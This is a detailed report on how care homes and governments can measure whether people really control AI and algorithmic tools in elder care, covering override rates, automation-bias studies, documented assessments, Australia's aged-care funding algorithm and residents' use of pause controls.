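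Despite automation bias, doctors override medication alerts at high rates, probably because an alert interrupts something they have already decided to do and overriding it is the easy option. Accepting is easier when the software has drafted a care note or calculated a number of care hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A home should expect few overrides of any kind if its software lets staff accept a recommendation with one tap but requires a typed explanation for an override.

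### How often people accept wrong advice

To measure h and f, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did this with 59 nurses and nine physicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether the recommendation was right, and gained or lost ten points.

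They rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and 112 of 680 right ones, so h was 0.50, f was 0.16, and the override rate was 34%. If the staff at invented home B behaved like this, they would override about 198 of their 1,000 recommendations, twice as many as A's staff, but would catch only 50 errors, compared with 80 at A.

Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them. Staff who report scepticism about the software in a care home's survey may therefore still accept its errors.

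The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to care homes. More than half the recommendations were wrong, an error rate no home would tolerate for long. Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 unanswered cases as rejections. Excluding those cases, participants rejected 13% of correct recommendations and accepted 52% of wrong ones. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences. Most importantly, nobody judged the cases without AI, so some participants might have made the same mistakes on their own. The 50% acceptance rate for wrong recommendations is therefore best read as an upper limit on automation bias in this experiment.

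Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

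Other experiments have found much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, reported a rate of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form". In the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those 120 met a strict definition of harm from the pathologist adopting the AI's error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% is the relevant figure for judging whether people catch errors, although a supplier would naturally quote the 0.2%.

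Some of this variation comes from what researchers count as automation bias, and some from how plausible the errors look and how much the readers know. Care workers who know a resident well might do better than the nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, who had only a few lines of text about a stranger, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

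Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. The simplest measures are over-reliance, the share of wrong advice people accept (1 − h), and under-reliance, the share of right advice they reject (f). Invented home A has 20% over-reliance and 2% under-reliance, while invented home B has 90% and 10%. Raees and Papangelis point out that the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI does not show whether their reliance was appropriate. The override rate has the same defect because it is roughly one minus that share.

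Two further scores depend on what the participant thought before seeing the advice. The participant first decides alone, then sees the recommendation and makes a final decision. The scores include only cases in which the first decision and the recommendation differ and one of them is right.

| First judgment | Recommendation | Final decision | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
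| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out the formulas, which in these terms are:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

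Relative self-reliance shows whether care workers accept wrong recommendations because they don't know better or because they defer to the software. Suppose a new worker and an experienced one each see 100 wrong recommendations and override 45, so that h is 0.45 for both. The new worker would have judged 50 of the cases correctly by herself but deferred in five of those, so her relative self-reliance is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The experienced worker would have judged 90 correctly but deferred in 45, so hers is 50%. The new worker needs to learn more about the residents, but the experienced worker already knows enough, and her manager should find out why she defers.

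Scoring wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice separately can also show whether experienced people judge advice better or simply reject more of it. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* gave medical students and primary care physicians invented AI advice on ear infections. It scored how far wrong advice misled them and how far they kept to their own mistakes when the advice was right. Physicians with at least 11 years' experience had the lowest scores on both (0.9 and 0.68, against 1.4 and 1.1 for students). If they had simply rejected more advice, their second score should have been higher.

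These measures are hard to use in a working care home. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected a first judgment, but a home whose software displays its recommendation immediately has no such judgment to compare. The home could hide the recommendation for a sample of cases until the worker had entered her own view. But this would probably make her reliance on the software look better than usual, because Raees and Papangelis list techniques that force people to think among the few interventions that helped. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their typical scores are a poor benchmark for trained staff.

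### Breaking the total down

Most homes will have only an override log, but even that can reveal a good deal if somebody divides up the total.

The recorded reasons show how many overrides were disagreements. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These are planned follow-ups and should not be counted as rejections of the advice. An auditor can check whether clinicians who said they would repeat the measurement did so. If they rarely did, they were probably choosing whichever reason made the alert go away.

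Breaking override rates down by staff member can show which workers accept every recommendation. If a worker at hypothetical home A checked recommendations as well as her colleagues do, she would have only about a 0.6% chance of accepting 50 typical ones in a row. The reason may be innocent, such as an unusually simple set of cases, or troubling, such as pressure from managers to follow the algorithm, so a manager should ask her about it before drawing conclusions.

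Override rates can also differ widely between shifts. Suppose staff override 97 of 700 recommendations by day and three of 300 at night. The overall rate is 10%, which looks like that of A or B. But if the system is wrong 10% of the time at night as well, the night staff catch at most three of 30 errors. Even if the rates were equal, the missed errors could be more serious on one shift. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not measurably change how often automation bias occurred, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

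Differences between groups of patients can be larger still. In the painkiller study, the override rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and 4% for the others. In a care home, the most important comparison may be between residents who can contradict the system and those who can't. If the software wrongly reports that a resident slept well, she may tell a care worker that she didn't. A resident with advanced dementia probably won't, so staff may override fewer errors about the residents who most need others to notice those errors.

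Whether overrides add or reduce care also matters. Staff who mostly override the system to check on a resident or call a doctor are adding care, whereas staff who mostly cancel visits may just be short of time. Where an algorithm sets home-care hours, the log should show how many overrides raised the hours and how many cut them. If nearly all cut hours, the assessors have real control over the algorithm, but applicants may benefit little from that control.

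None of these breakdowns includes the errors that staff accepted. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of accepted outputs afterwards. At invented home A, a sample of 100 accepted recommendations would contain about two wrong ones, and at B about ten. If the home also checks its overrides, it can estimate h. At B, ten wrong in the sample implies about 90 among the 900 accepted recommendations. Ten of B's 100 overrides corrected an error, so h is about 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. A's sample could easily contain anywhere from zero to five wrong recommendations by chance, which would put its h between 64% and 100%, still far above B's 10%.

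At three minutes a case, checking 100 accepted recommendations and about 100 overrides takes ten hours a month, which is half of B's review time. The checker should judge each case before she sees the recommendation, or its errors may mislead her too. Some cases will remain undecidable, because nobody can establish on Friday whether it was right to let a resident sleep on Tuesday night. Seeding errors is another way to estimate h, and it avoids this problem because the right answer is known in advance.

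### The rate as a warning signal

A home should still track its override rate. The rate takes almost no effort to collect, and a sudden change or an extreme value is a good reason to investigate.

Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 kinds of alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 experts reviewed eight of the 11. It traced the overrides mainly to the alert's design in three cases and to overlapping workflows in one. The other four alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements. One of the badly designed alerts warned that a new patient's medications had not been verified, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It appeared when doctors entered the process by mistake before the pharmacists had done their part. The high override rate therefore mainly reflected the alert's design and was not proof that the doctors were independent-minded or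 careless.

Override rates for three of the eleven alerts had risen sharply during the six months. One of these alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, and most of its overrides came from one location. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no change to the software. Interviews turned up several causes, including the Mayo Clinic's decision to end universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time. The researchers could tell from the override rate that something was wrong and roughly where, but they had to talk to the alert's users to find out what.

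An override rate close to zero is probably the most useful warning for a care home. If staff at the hypothetical home B overrode five recommendations in a month, they could have caught at most five of the 100 errors, and the manager could work this out without reviewing any cases. At the 10% rate given for B, she would see nothing unusual.

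## Documented human assessment

A documented human assessment is a record that a named person judged the case and gave reasons. It is meant to supply information missing from the override log. When a care worker accepts a recommendation, the log shows only that she accepted it, whether she thought about the case for five minutes or tapped the screen on her way down the corridor. The usual indicator is the share of outputs that have a documented assessment. This share could be 100% at both of the hypothetical homes A and B, because B's staff can file a record for every wrong recommendation they accept, so it means little until somebody reads the records.

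### What a record needs

| Item | Entry that helps | Entry that shows little |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed | A named person with her role and her own login | "Night staff" |
| What she saw | The resident in person at 07:00, and last week's notes | "Records reviewed" |
| Her own view before the output | A view that the software stored before it displayed the recommendation | A view she wrote afterwards |
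| Reasons | Facts about this resident that bear on the decision | "Clinically appropriate" |
| Decision | What she accepted, changed or rejected, and what care followed | "Case closed" |
| Power over the outcome | Whether she was allowed to change the result, and whether a change would have lasted | "Human in the loop" |

An entry is evidence of judgment to the extent that someone who had not judged the case would be unlikely to write it. At home A, an invented example, the software recommends letting a resident sleep until nine. The worker writes that he is normally up by six, that she found him hot and confused at seven, and that she called the doctor. A worker who had not checked on him would have had trouble writing that.

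Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of careful reviews and 5% of careless ones leave an entry with a telling fact of this kind. An inspector who starts out thinking that a review is equally likely to be careful or careless would be about 92% sure it was careful after reading such an entry. If all reviewers tick a box, whether they are careful or careless, the tick should leave her at 50%.

A signature shows who was logged in and when. A ticked box ("I have reviewed this recommendation") adds a claim of review, but staff can tick it without reviewing anything, and the software may not let them close the case until they do. Copied text looks more like reasoning, although "stable, continue to monitor" would fit nearly any resident. An auditor can find copied text by counting how many records share the same sentences. Identical daily entries may be appropriate for one resident whose needs haven't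 changed for a month, but the same sentences about thirty different residents are harder to explain.

A poor record doesn't prove poor judgment, though. A good nurse on a busy night may examine a resident properly and write four words about it. If a home criticises staff for short entries, the entries will probably get longer, but the judgment behind them may not change.

### Recording a view before the output

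Even specific reasons are less informative if the worker wrote them after seeing the recommendation, because people can usually find a reason to support a recommendation and a reader can't tell which came first. Most of the experiments on appropriate reliance addressed this by collecting a first judgment before showing the recommendation. A home can do the same by recording and locking the worker's assessment before the software displays its output.

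Suppose staff at two invented homes, A and B, record their first view on 200 randomly chosen recommendations a month, and each home overrides 20 of them. Staff at A initially disagree with 28 recommendations and give way on eight, while staff at B disagree with 50 and give way on 30. Both homes have a 10% override rate, but staff abandon their own view in 29% of disagreements at A and 60% at B.

Workers can be right to defer to the software. Perhaps 20 of the 30 changes at B corrected a worker's mistake, and only ten replaced a correct view with a wrong one. The manager would have to examine the 30 cases to find out, but that is much less work than examining all 200, and she can start without knowing how often the software is wrong.

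This method has drawbacks. At one extra minute per case, 200 cases take more than three hours a month, about a sixth of B's review time. It won't work for a fall alert, because nobody should write down an opinion before going to help. Workers may also learn to enter something vague, such as "monitor", which fits almost any recommendation. A short list of definite options would therefore work better than free text. The sampled cases will probably make the home look somewhat better than it is, as with any test that asks for a first judgment.

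### AI-written care notes

Case-specific detail is good evidence of judgment only if a person supplied it. An AI care-note tool can add such detail whether or not anyone thought about the case. If it did so in the made-up example above, careless reviews would include such detail about as often as careful ones, and the inspector would be back at 50%.

*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that uses a large language model to turn audio recordings of care into draft notes. The researchers developed it over 15 months in Austrian nursing homes with 24 care workers and 19 residents. They first tested it on four staged conversations and then made 40 recordings of real care. All the summaries contained information useful for care records, but they also included content that was inaccurate or didn't belong there.

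The model also made incorrect inferences, which are especially troublesome in a record of human judgment. If a resident says she isn't hungry and the draft states that she has lost her appetite, the draft has turned a passing remark into something like a clinical finding, and the next nurse will reasonably assume that a colleague made it. An audio recording also misses what the worker saw, so a wince or an untouched plate gets into the note only if somebody mentions it aloud or types it in later.

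The study doesn't give a rate of errors per note. It groups inaccurate content with content that is merely irrelevant, and a commercial product may do better or worse than a prototype. It also doesn't show how many errors busy staff would catch. But its findings are a reason to track the share of drafts that staff approve unchanged. If nearly every draft contains something that should be removed, a home whose staff approve 95% of drafts unchanged is probably letting most of that content through.

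To compute that share, the home has to keep both the draft and the final version and mark which words a person wrote. This matters most for the reasons field, because software could make a recommendation and then draft the care worker's reasons for agreeing with it. The file would look excellent even though the care worker had not written those reasons. The home should also record whether the person who approved a note was present for the events in it, much as the European Commission's exemption for interview summaries depends on the case handler's presence.

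### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

A record can satisfy the first five rows of the table and still fail the last if the person who made the assessment had no power over the outcome. This is largely the situation in Australia. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool has set how much funding older people get under Support at Home, the national home care programme. The eight funding levels range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

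An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers, using one or more of 11 clinical tests where they apply. The algorithm then takes account of what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, state that the funding result for ongoing home support "must be accepted by the assessor". The legal rules fix the criteria for each level, and the department interprets them as not letting anyone recommend or approve a different level.

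Assessors can still use the override function to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life support. The software then prompts them for a reason, and the department monitors how often each assessment organisation uses the function. Assessors may not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news outlet, reports that assessors had heard they would be able to apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the decision to remove this power dated from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year and a half before the launch. Yet the department's papers include a script for phoning assessment organisations on the eve of the launch about the limits. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped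 design the tool, called the outcome a betrayal of what the group had intended.

### The government's defence

Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that in February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Rae claimed that the algorithm doesn't replace assessors, but workers dispute this, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). The department argues in its papers that assessors use their clinical judgment to complete the tool, the algorithm works from what they enter, and people with similar needs therefore get similar funding.

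The defence has some force. Assessors' skill matters because bad answers would produce bad results, and if every assessor could change the level, two people with the same needs might well get different amounts. But assessors supply evidence for the decision without controlling it, since they can't refuse or change a result they think is wrong. At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors are for if they can't override the algorithm and it doesn't use their qualitative input.

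The department has also attributed wrong results to assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Some wrong results surely come from wrong answers, but an assessor who entered everything accurately would take the blame for a result she was forbidden to correct. This is very close to the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

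Critics often call the tool AI, while the department describes it as a set of rules applied to the assessor's answers. The Australian National Audit Office also calls it a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. That description fits most of the tool, but according to an internal email from October 2025, the compounding factors come from regression equations, which are formulas estimated from data. The label doesn't affect the assessor's control. She has less control under a simple rule she must follow than with a complicated learned model whose advice she may reject.

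The department's evidence for the algorithm starts with a 2023 trial that collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data, and the review is among the released papers. Assessors had used the tests for incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of cases, or at most about 660, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them. The reviewers mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. They said that an important limit on their opinion was the possibility that a human would still make the final decision. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human.

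### What the Australian counts can show

If every assessor follows the guidance, there will be no overrides of ongoing home-support levels. The count would be zero whether assessors agreed with every result or half of them thought the algorithm was badly wrong. An override rate can't be calculated either, because assessors could not have rejected any of these results, which makes the denominator zero.

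A combined figure would be worse because it would look like a real rate. Suppose an organisation completes 1,000 assessments. Its staff are not allowed to override the 900 that concern ongoing home support, and they override 30 of the other 100. The organisation could truthfully report an override rate of 3%, although the rate was 30% where overrides were allowed.

Assessors may also express disagreement in ways that an override log doesn't record. An assessor who expects a low result might score a person's difficulties as more severe to compensate. A log of answers changed after the assessor saw the result would show some of these cases, but not those in which the assessor guessed the result beforehand.

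The formal ways to change a result are limited. If the assessment contains an error, a delegate (the person with legal power to approve services) can ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. The older person can ask the department to review the decision within 28 days of receiving the notice. Since July 2026 assessors have also been able to refer decisions they consider wrong to the department, but they do not decide the outcome.

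News coverage in 2026 often cited a figure of about 800, which in the Hindustan Times article is the number of older people who had asked for a review, not the number of complaints. A later or fuller count is 989 review requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. This count comes from Senate hearings, as reported in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition politician David Batt. The page describes the change as a fivefold increase in half the time, but the monthly rate is about 14 times as high.

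Rae gave a less alarming figure in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said that about half of one per cent of assessments go to review, and that assessors completed more than 130,000 in the March quarter. At that pace there would be about 217,000 assessments in five months, and 989 is 0.46% of them, so the two sides' figures are consistent.

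The half of one per cent is the rate at which people request reviews, so it can't serve as an error rate. People often don't know how the algorithm reached their level, which makes it hard to see what to challenge, and many will find the process too tiring to start. Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of 541 requests. The department upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The department therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions it ruled on. People with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to persist, so the error rate among all assessments is presumably far below 59%, but it could easily be above 0.5%.

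It would also help to know why the 132 changed. If reviewers must follow the same rules as assessors, they may have only corrected wrong answers. A person whose answers were accurate but whose result was unsuitable would then have gained nothing by asking for a review.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably, and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The trials and consultations the department cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) covers the report in detail.

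He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that miscalculated people's debts to the government. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Anderson said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. An official had written in the internal email from October 2025 that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both claims can be true, because the calculation may be simple enough for any statistician to follow, but the legal rules left out the regression equations, so an outsider couldn't reproduce a result. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6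 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

The Australian ombudsman found that the department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. An assessor's name on file therefore doesn't guarantee that a qualified person did the assessment. There are also doubts about what assessors saw. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that some organisations were doing all their assessments by phone or video to clear backlogs, and that one older couple had to assess each other's needs over the phone. The department replied that most assessments since December 2024 had been face to face.

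The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the watchdog raised serious questions about the results, many of them inappropriate, but "many" is not based on a measured rate. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, whom the system gave a wait of ten to eleven months despite her extensive needs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the features of the programme that are speeding up older people's decline.

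Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower route for escalating complex cases. The government expects a further review route, for exceptional circumstances, to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

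In November 2026 the Senate committee inquiring into Support at Home went further than the government. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including immediately changing the law to allow a human override at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate people's needs. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, had already introduced a bill to restore the override.

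Letting assessors override the algorithm during the assessment would give them control that a later review doesn't, because the older person wouldn't have to notice the mistake, find the energy to contest it and wait for an answer. It would also make the override count informative again, with the same limits as any override rate. The count would not show who was right when assessors and the algorithm disagreed.

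Before any change in the law, the department could start measuring how often assessors disagree with the tool by having them enter the level they would choose before it displays its own. These entries need not affect anyone's funding. If assessors would have chosen a different level in 2% of cases, a review route for exceptions might be enough. If they would have chosen a higher level in 30%, those cases would be hard to call exceptional, and independent clinicians could examine a sample to see whether the assessor's level or the tool's better matched the person's needs.

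## Pause, stop and opt-out use by older people

The most direct evidence of residents' control that a care home can collect is a count of how often they switch off a bed sensor or mute a talking device themselves. Response times, overrides and written assessments record what staff do. The count is useful for monitors and companion devices, but not for algorithms that set home-care hours, because the person receiving care has nothing to switch off and can only contest the result.

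### Four ways of stopping a system

A privacy pause is a short break that the resident chooses, for instance while she washes or has visitors. An emergency stop ends something going wrong at that moment, such as a robot driving towards her. Withdrawal of consent permanently ends the system's use on one person. Suspension takes the system out of service for everybody, and the EU AI Act will sometimes require deployers to do this.

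| Act | Who can do it | What should stop | What may keep recording | What the log should hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy pause | The resident, or someone she asks | Sensing and sending, for as long as she chooses | Other devices, or storage inside the same device | Who asked, when it stopped, when and why it restarted |
| Emergency stop | Anyone in the room | The action in progress | The event log, which investigators will need | Trigger, time, who restarted it |
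| Withdrawal of consent | The resident or her legal representative | All use of the system on her | Devices that serve a roommate | Date of the request, date of removal, what happened to old data |
| Suspension | The organisation, sometimes on a regulator's order | The system for everybody | Any separate system | Reason, number of people affected, conditions for restarting |

A total that mixes pauses by residents with those by staff or software doesn't show how often residents use the control. For example, if a hypothetical home with 60 residents switches its system off for a weekend to install an update and logs 60 pauses, it can report one pause per resident that month although no resident paused the system. Software can also inflate the count by ending sessions itself. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, interviewed people with cognitive impairment about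 conversational health apps, some of which broke off long chats and suggested another activity. If the log records only "session ended", a reader can't tell whether the app or the user ended the chat.

A pause may also stop less than the resident thinks. Caine, Zimmerman and colleagues (2011) built DigiSwitch, a home-monitoring device that let older adults see the information it collected and temporarily stop sending it. This kind of pause keeps relatives from watching, but a device can still store data it doesn't send, so the log should record whether a pause stops sending, storage or both.

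The British HEmiSPHERE study put sensors in the homes of people having a hip or knee replaced. According to its protocol, *Using home sensing technology to assess outcome and recovery*, participants could pause the system or delete up to 24 hours of past data. Someone who forgot to pause it before guests arrived could still erase the evening's data afterwards. A home with this function should count deletions as well as pauses, since deleting a recording is about as clear an objection as pausing in advance.

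### The controls older people want

Much of the research on this comes from Clara Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge and colleagues (2022) asked 825 members of an American online research panel to rate the importance of five options. The ability to pause a technology at home for privacy ranked highest, with 94% rating it very or extremely important. The figure was 88% for controlling when a video robot is on, 84% for trying a technology before keeping it, 76% for occasional reminders of what it collects, and 67% for having their main supporter check whether they had changed their mind.

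Of the 825 respondents, 496 were 65 or older, and 201 reported memory problems or had seen a doctor about them. But 96% were white, about three quarters had a college degree, and all could answer an online survey. The researchers also excluded the only two respondents who lived in assisted living. The results are therefore better evidence about people who may one day need care at home than about care-home residents.

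Respondents could also call a pause important without giving up anything for it, such as quicker help after a fall. People can value a lock on the bathroom door that they rarely use, so the 94% figure is compatible with very few pauses. Berridge and colleagues conclude that people's comfort with monitoring depends on having such controls. This is plausible, but they asked about comfort before asking about controls, so they didn't test whether removing the pause would make anyone less comfortable.

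People with dementia say they want much the same when asked. Turner and Berridge (2023), in *How I want technology used in my care*, studied the documented choices of people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, gives the counts for 29 of them, with one answer missing from the first row.

| Wish | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
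| To know if a technology is monitoring them | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To stop using a technology that makes them uncomfortable | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To pause a technology at home when they want privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| To be asked again in case their feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |

Five of the 29 did not want anyone to ask them again, so a care home that counts repeat conversations about consent should not assume that more are better for everyone.

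The participants recorded these choices in Let's Talk Tech, a web tool that a person in the early stages of dementia and a care partner complete together. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* explains that they can edit their answers later. Berridge (2024) reports in *Let's Talk Tech* that every pair finished with a written summary, and that care partners knew the other person's preferences better afterwards.

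A home can compare its log with a summary like this. Suppose a resident wrote three years ago that she wanted the camera off during her sister's visits, and she can no longer work the switch. Staff can pause the camera for her and log it as a staff pause based on her recorded wish. If her sister visits every week and the log shows no pauses, the home is ignoring her request.

### Pause controls in daily use

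Berridge and colleagues wrote in 2022 that technologies for ageing at home did not typically offer older people a way to pause them. That may be one reason published counts of real pauses are so scarce, and none seems to come from a care home. In a series of user studies, Caine and colleagues found that older adults could use DigiSwitch to view and direct the flow of their data, but being able to use a control in a study does not mean that people would use it in daily life.

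Grant, Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Home health monitoring around the time of surgery*, interviewed 13 HEmiSPHERE patients aged 63 to 89, who controlled their sensors from a tablet. One Sunday afternoon, a 70-year-old man with friends coming to dinner that evening found he had forgotten the passcode. He emailed the research team but got the code only after phoning, no earlier than the next day. The timing suggests that he wanted to pause the sensors, though he didn't say so. The protocol promised an answer within a working day, so even a reply that met it could have come long after the dinner. Another man could remember charging his tablet only once, and patients couldn't pause the sensors from a tablet with a flat battery.

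If the first man did want to pause the sensors, his log for that evening would look the same as that of someone who was happy to leave them on.

### Rates, delays and refusals

The basic measure is pauses per resident-month, meaning one resident living with the system for one month. Three pauses among 60 residents in a month give 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05, which is how often pauses happen in the home. If only 12 of the residents can reach the control and understand what it does, the rate at which residents who can use the control do so is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

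The share of residents able to use the control, 20% here, is probably more useful than either rate. A home can measure it by asking each resident to show how to pause the device and explain what would then stop. Without this share, the rate among able residents is easy to manipulate. If the home took the control away from six of its 12 able residents, choosing only those who never used it, the rate would double from 0.25 to 0.5.

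In hypothetical home A, 12 residents can use the pause control, and they pause the system three times a month. Hypothetical home B has put a labelled switch beside every bed, so 48 of its 60 residents can use the control, and they pause the system 12 times a month. Both homes have a monthly rate of 0.25 pauses per able resident, but four times as many people at B can stop the system. B's staff still accept 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations, so a home can give residents good control without checking its software well.

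The home should also report how many people paused, because all three pauses at A might come from one man whose son visits on Sundays. Yearly figures are much more reliable than monthly ones because the monthly numbers are so small. With 12 able residents and a true rate of 0.25 pauses per resident per month, a home would expect three pauses a month but would see none in about one month in 20 by chance alone, assuming pauses occur independently. With four able residents, it would see none in more than a third of months.

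The time from request to stop should be counted from when the resident first asks anyone, including out loud. Suppose a resident asks at 14:00 for the camera to be turned off before her daughter arrives at 14:30. The care worker has to find the manager, who switches it off at 15:40. The resident waited 100 minutes and may have had no private time with her daughter, but the software logged only the second or two between the manager's tap and the stop.

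Refusals don't appear in a log of completed pauses, so the home has to record requests separately. Suppose residents ask for a pause 20 times in a month, and staff refuse four requests and restart the system early after three others. The share refused or reversed is 35% (7 of 20), but the software's log would contain 16 pauses and no refusals. Some refusals may be right, for example when a resident has just fallen and can't remember it, so the best figure is not necessarily zero. The record of each refusal needs to include the reason and the name of the person who decided.

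An automatic restart counts as a reversal of the resident's pause only if she hadn't agreed to it. Berridge and colleagues report that companies have resisted pause functions because older people, especially those with dementia, might forget to turn the device back on. The researchers suggest a timer that restarts the device, with a signal that it is restarting. This seems to answer the objection well, provided the resident can extend the pause when she notices the signal.

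The home should also record what care it offered during the pause, such as a call bell within reach or a visit at an agreed time. If it offers nothing, residents have to choose between privacy and safety, and will probably pause the sensor rarely. The substitute can also be as intrusive as the sensor. A resident with company, for example, may well prefer a bed sensor to a care worker coming to the door every 15 minutes.

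### When nobody pauses

A pause count of zero has at least four possible explanations besides residents being content, though a home with no pauses will be tempted to report contentment.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Contentment | Residents can show how to pause, expect no penalty for it, and decline when staff offer |
| Ignorance | They don't know that the device records them, or that it has a pause |
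| Inability | They know about the control but can't reach, unlock or work it |
| Fear of losing care | They could pause, but expect slower help or a move if they do |
| Resignation | They would like it off, but think that asking is pointless |

Older people sometimes leave a monitoring system on because they are content with it. Grant and colleagues' patients could have the system switched off while they were in hospital, and all of them left it on. But these were volunteers, and 12 of the 35 patients seen in the clinic had declined to take part, so the people most likely to pause may never have had the sensors. *In-Home Monitoring Technology for Aging in Place* notes that some residents quickly forget the equipment, while others find it irritating and change their routines. Residents who forget a sensor may be comfortable with it, but they aren't deciding each day to leave it on.

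People are likely not to know what they have agreed to, even after a careful consent process. *“A Question of Trust” and “a Leap of Faith”* (Kennedy, Huxtable and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people from seven homes with a related sensor system. They were satisfied with how the researchers had sought their consent, but had trouble recalling and understanding what they had agreed to. Five of the seven households had links to the university that ran the project, so care-home residents would probably have more trouble.

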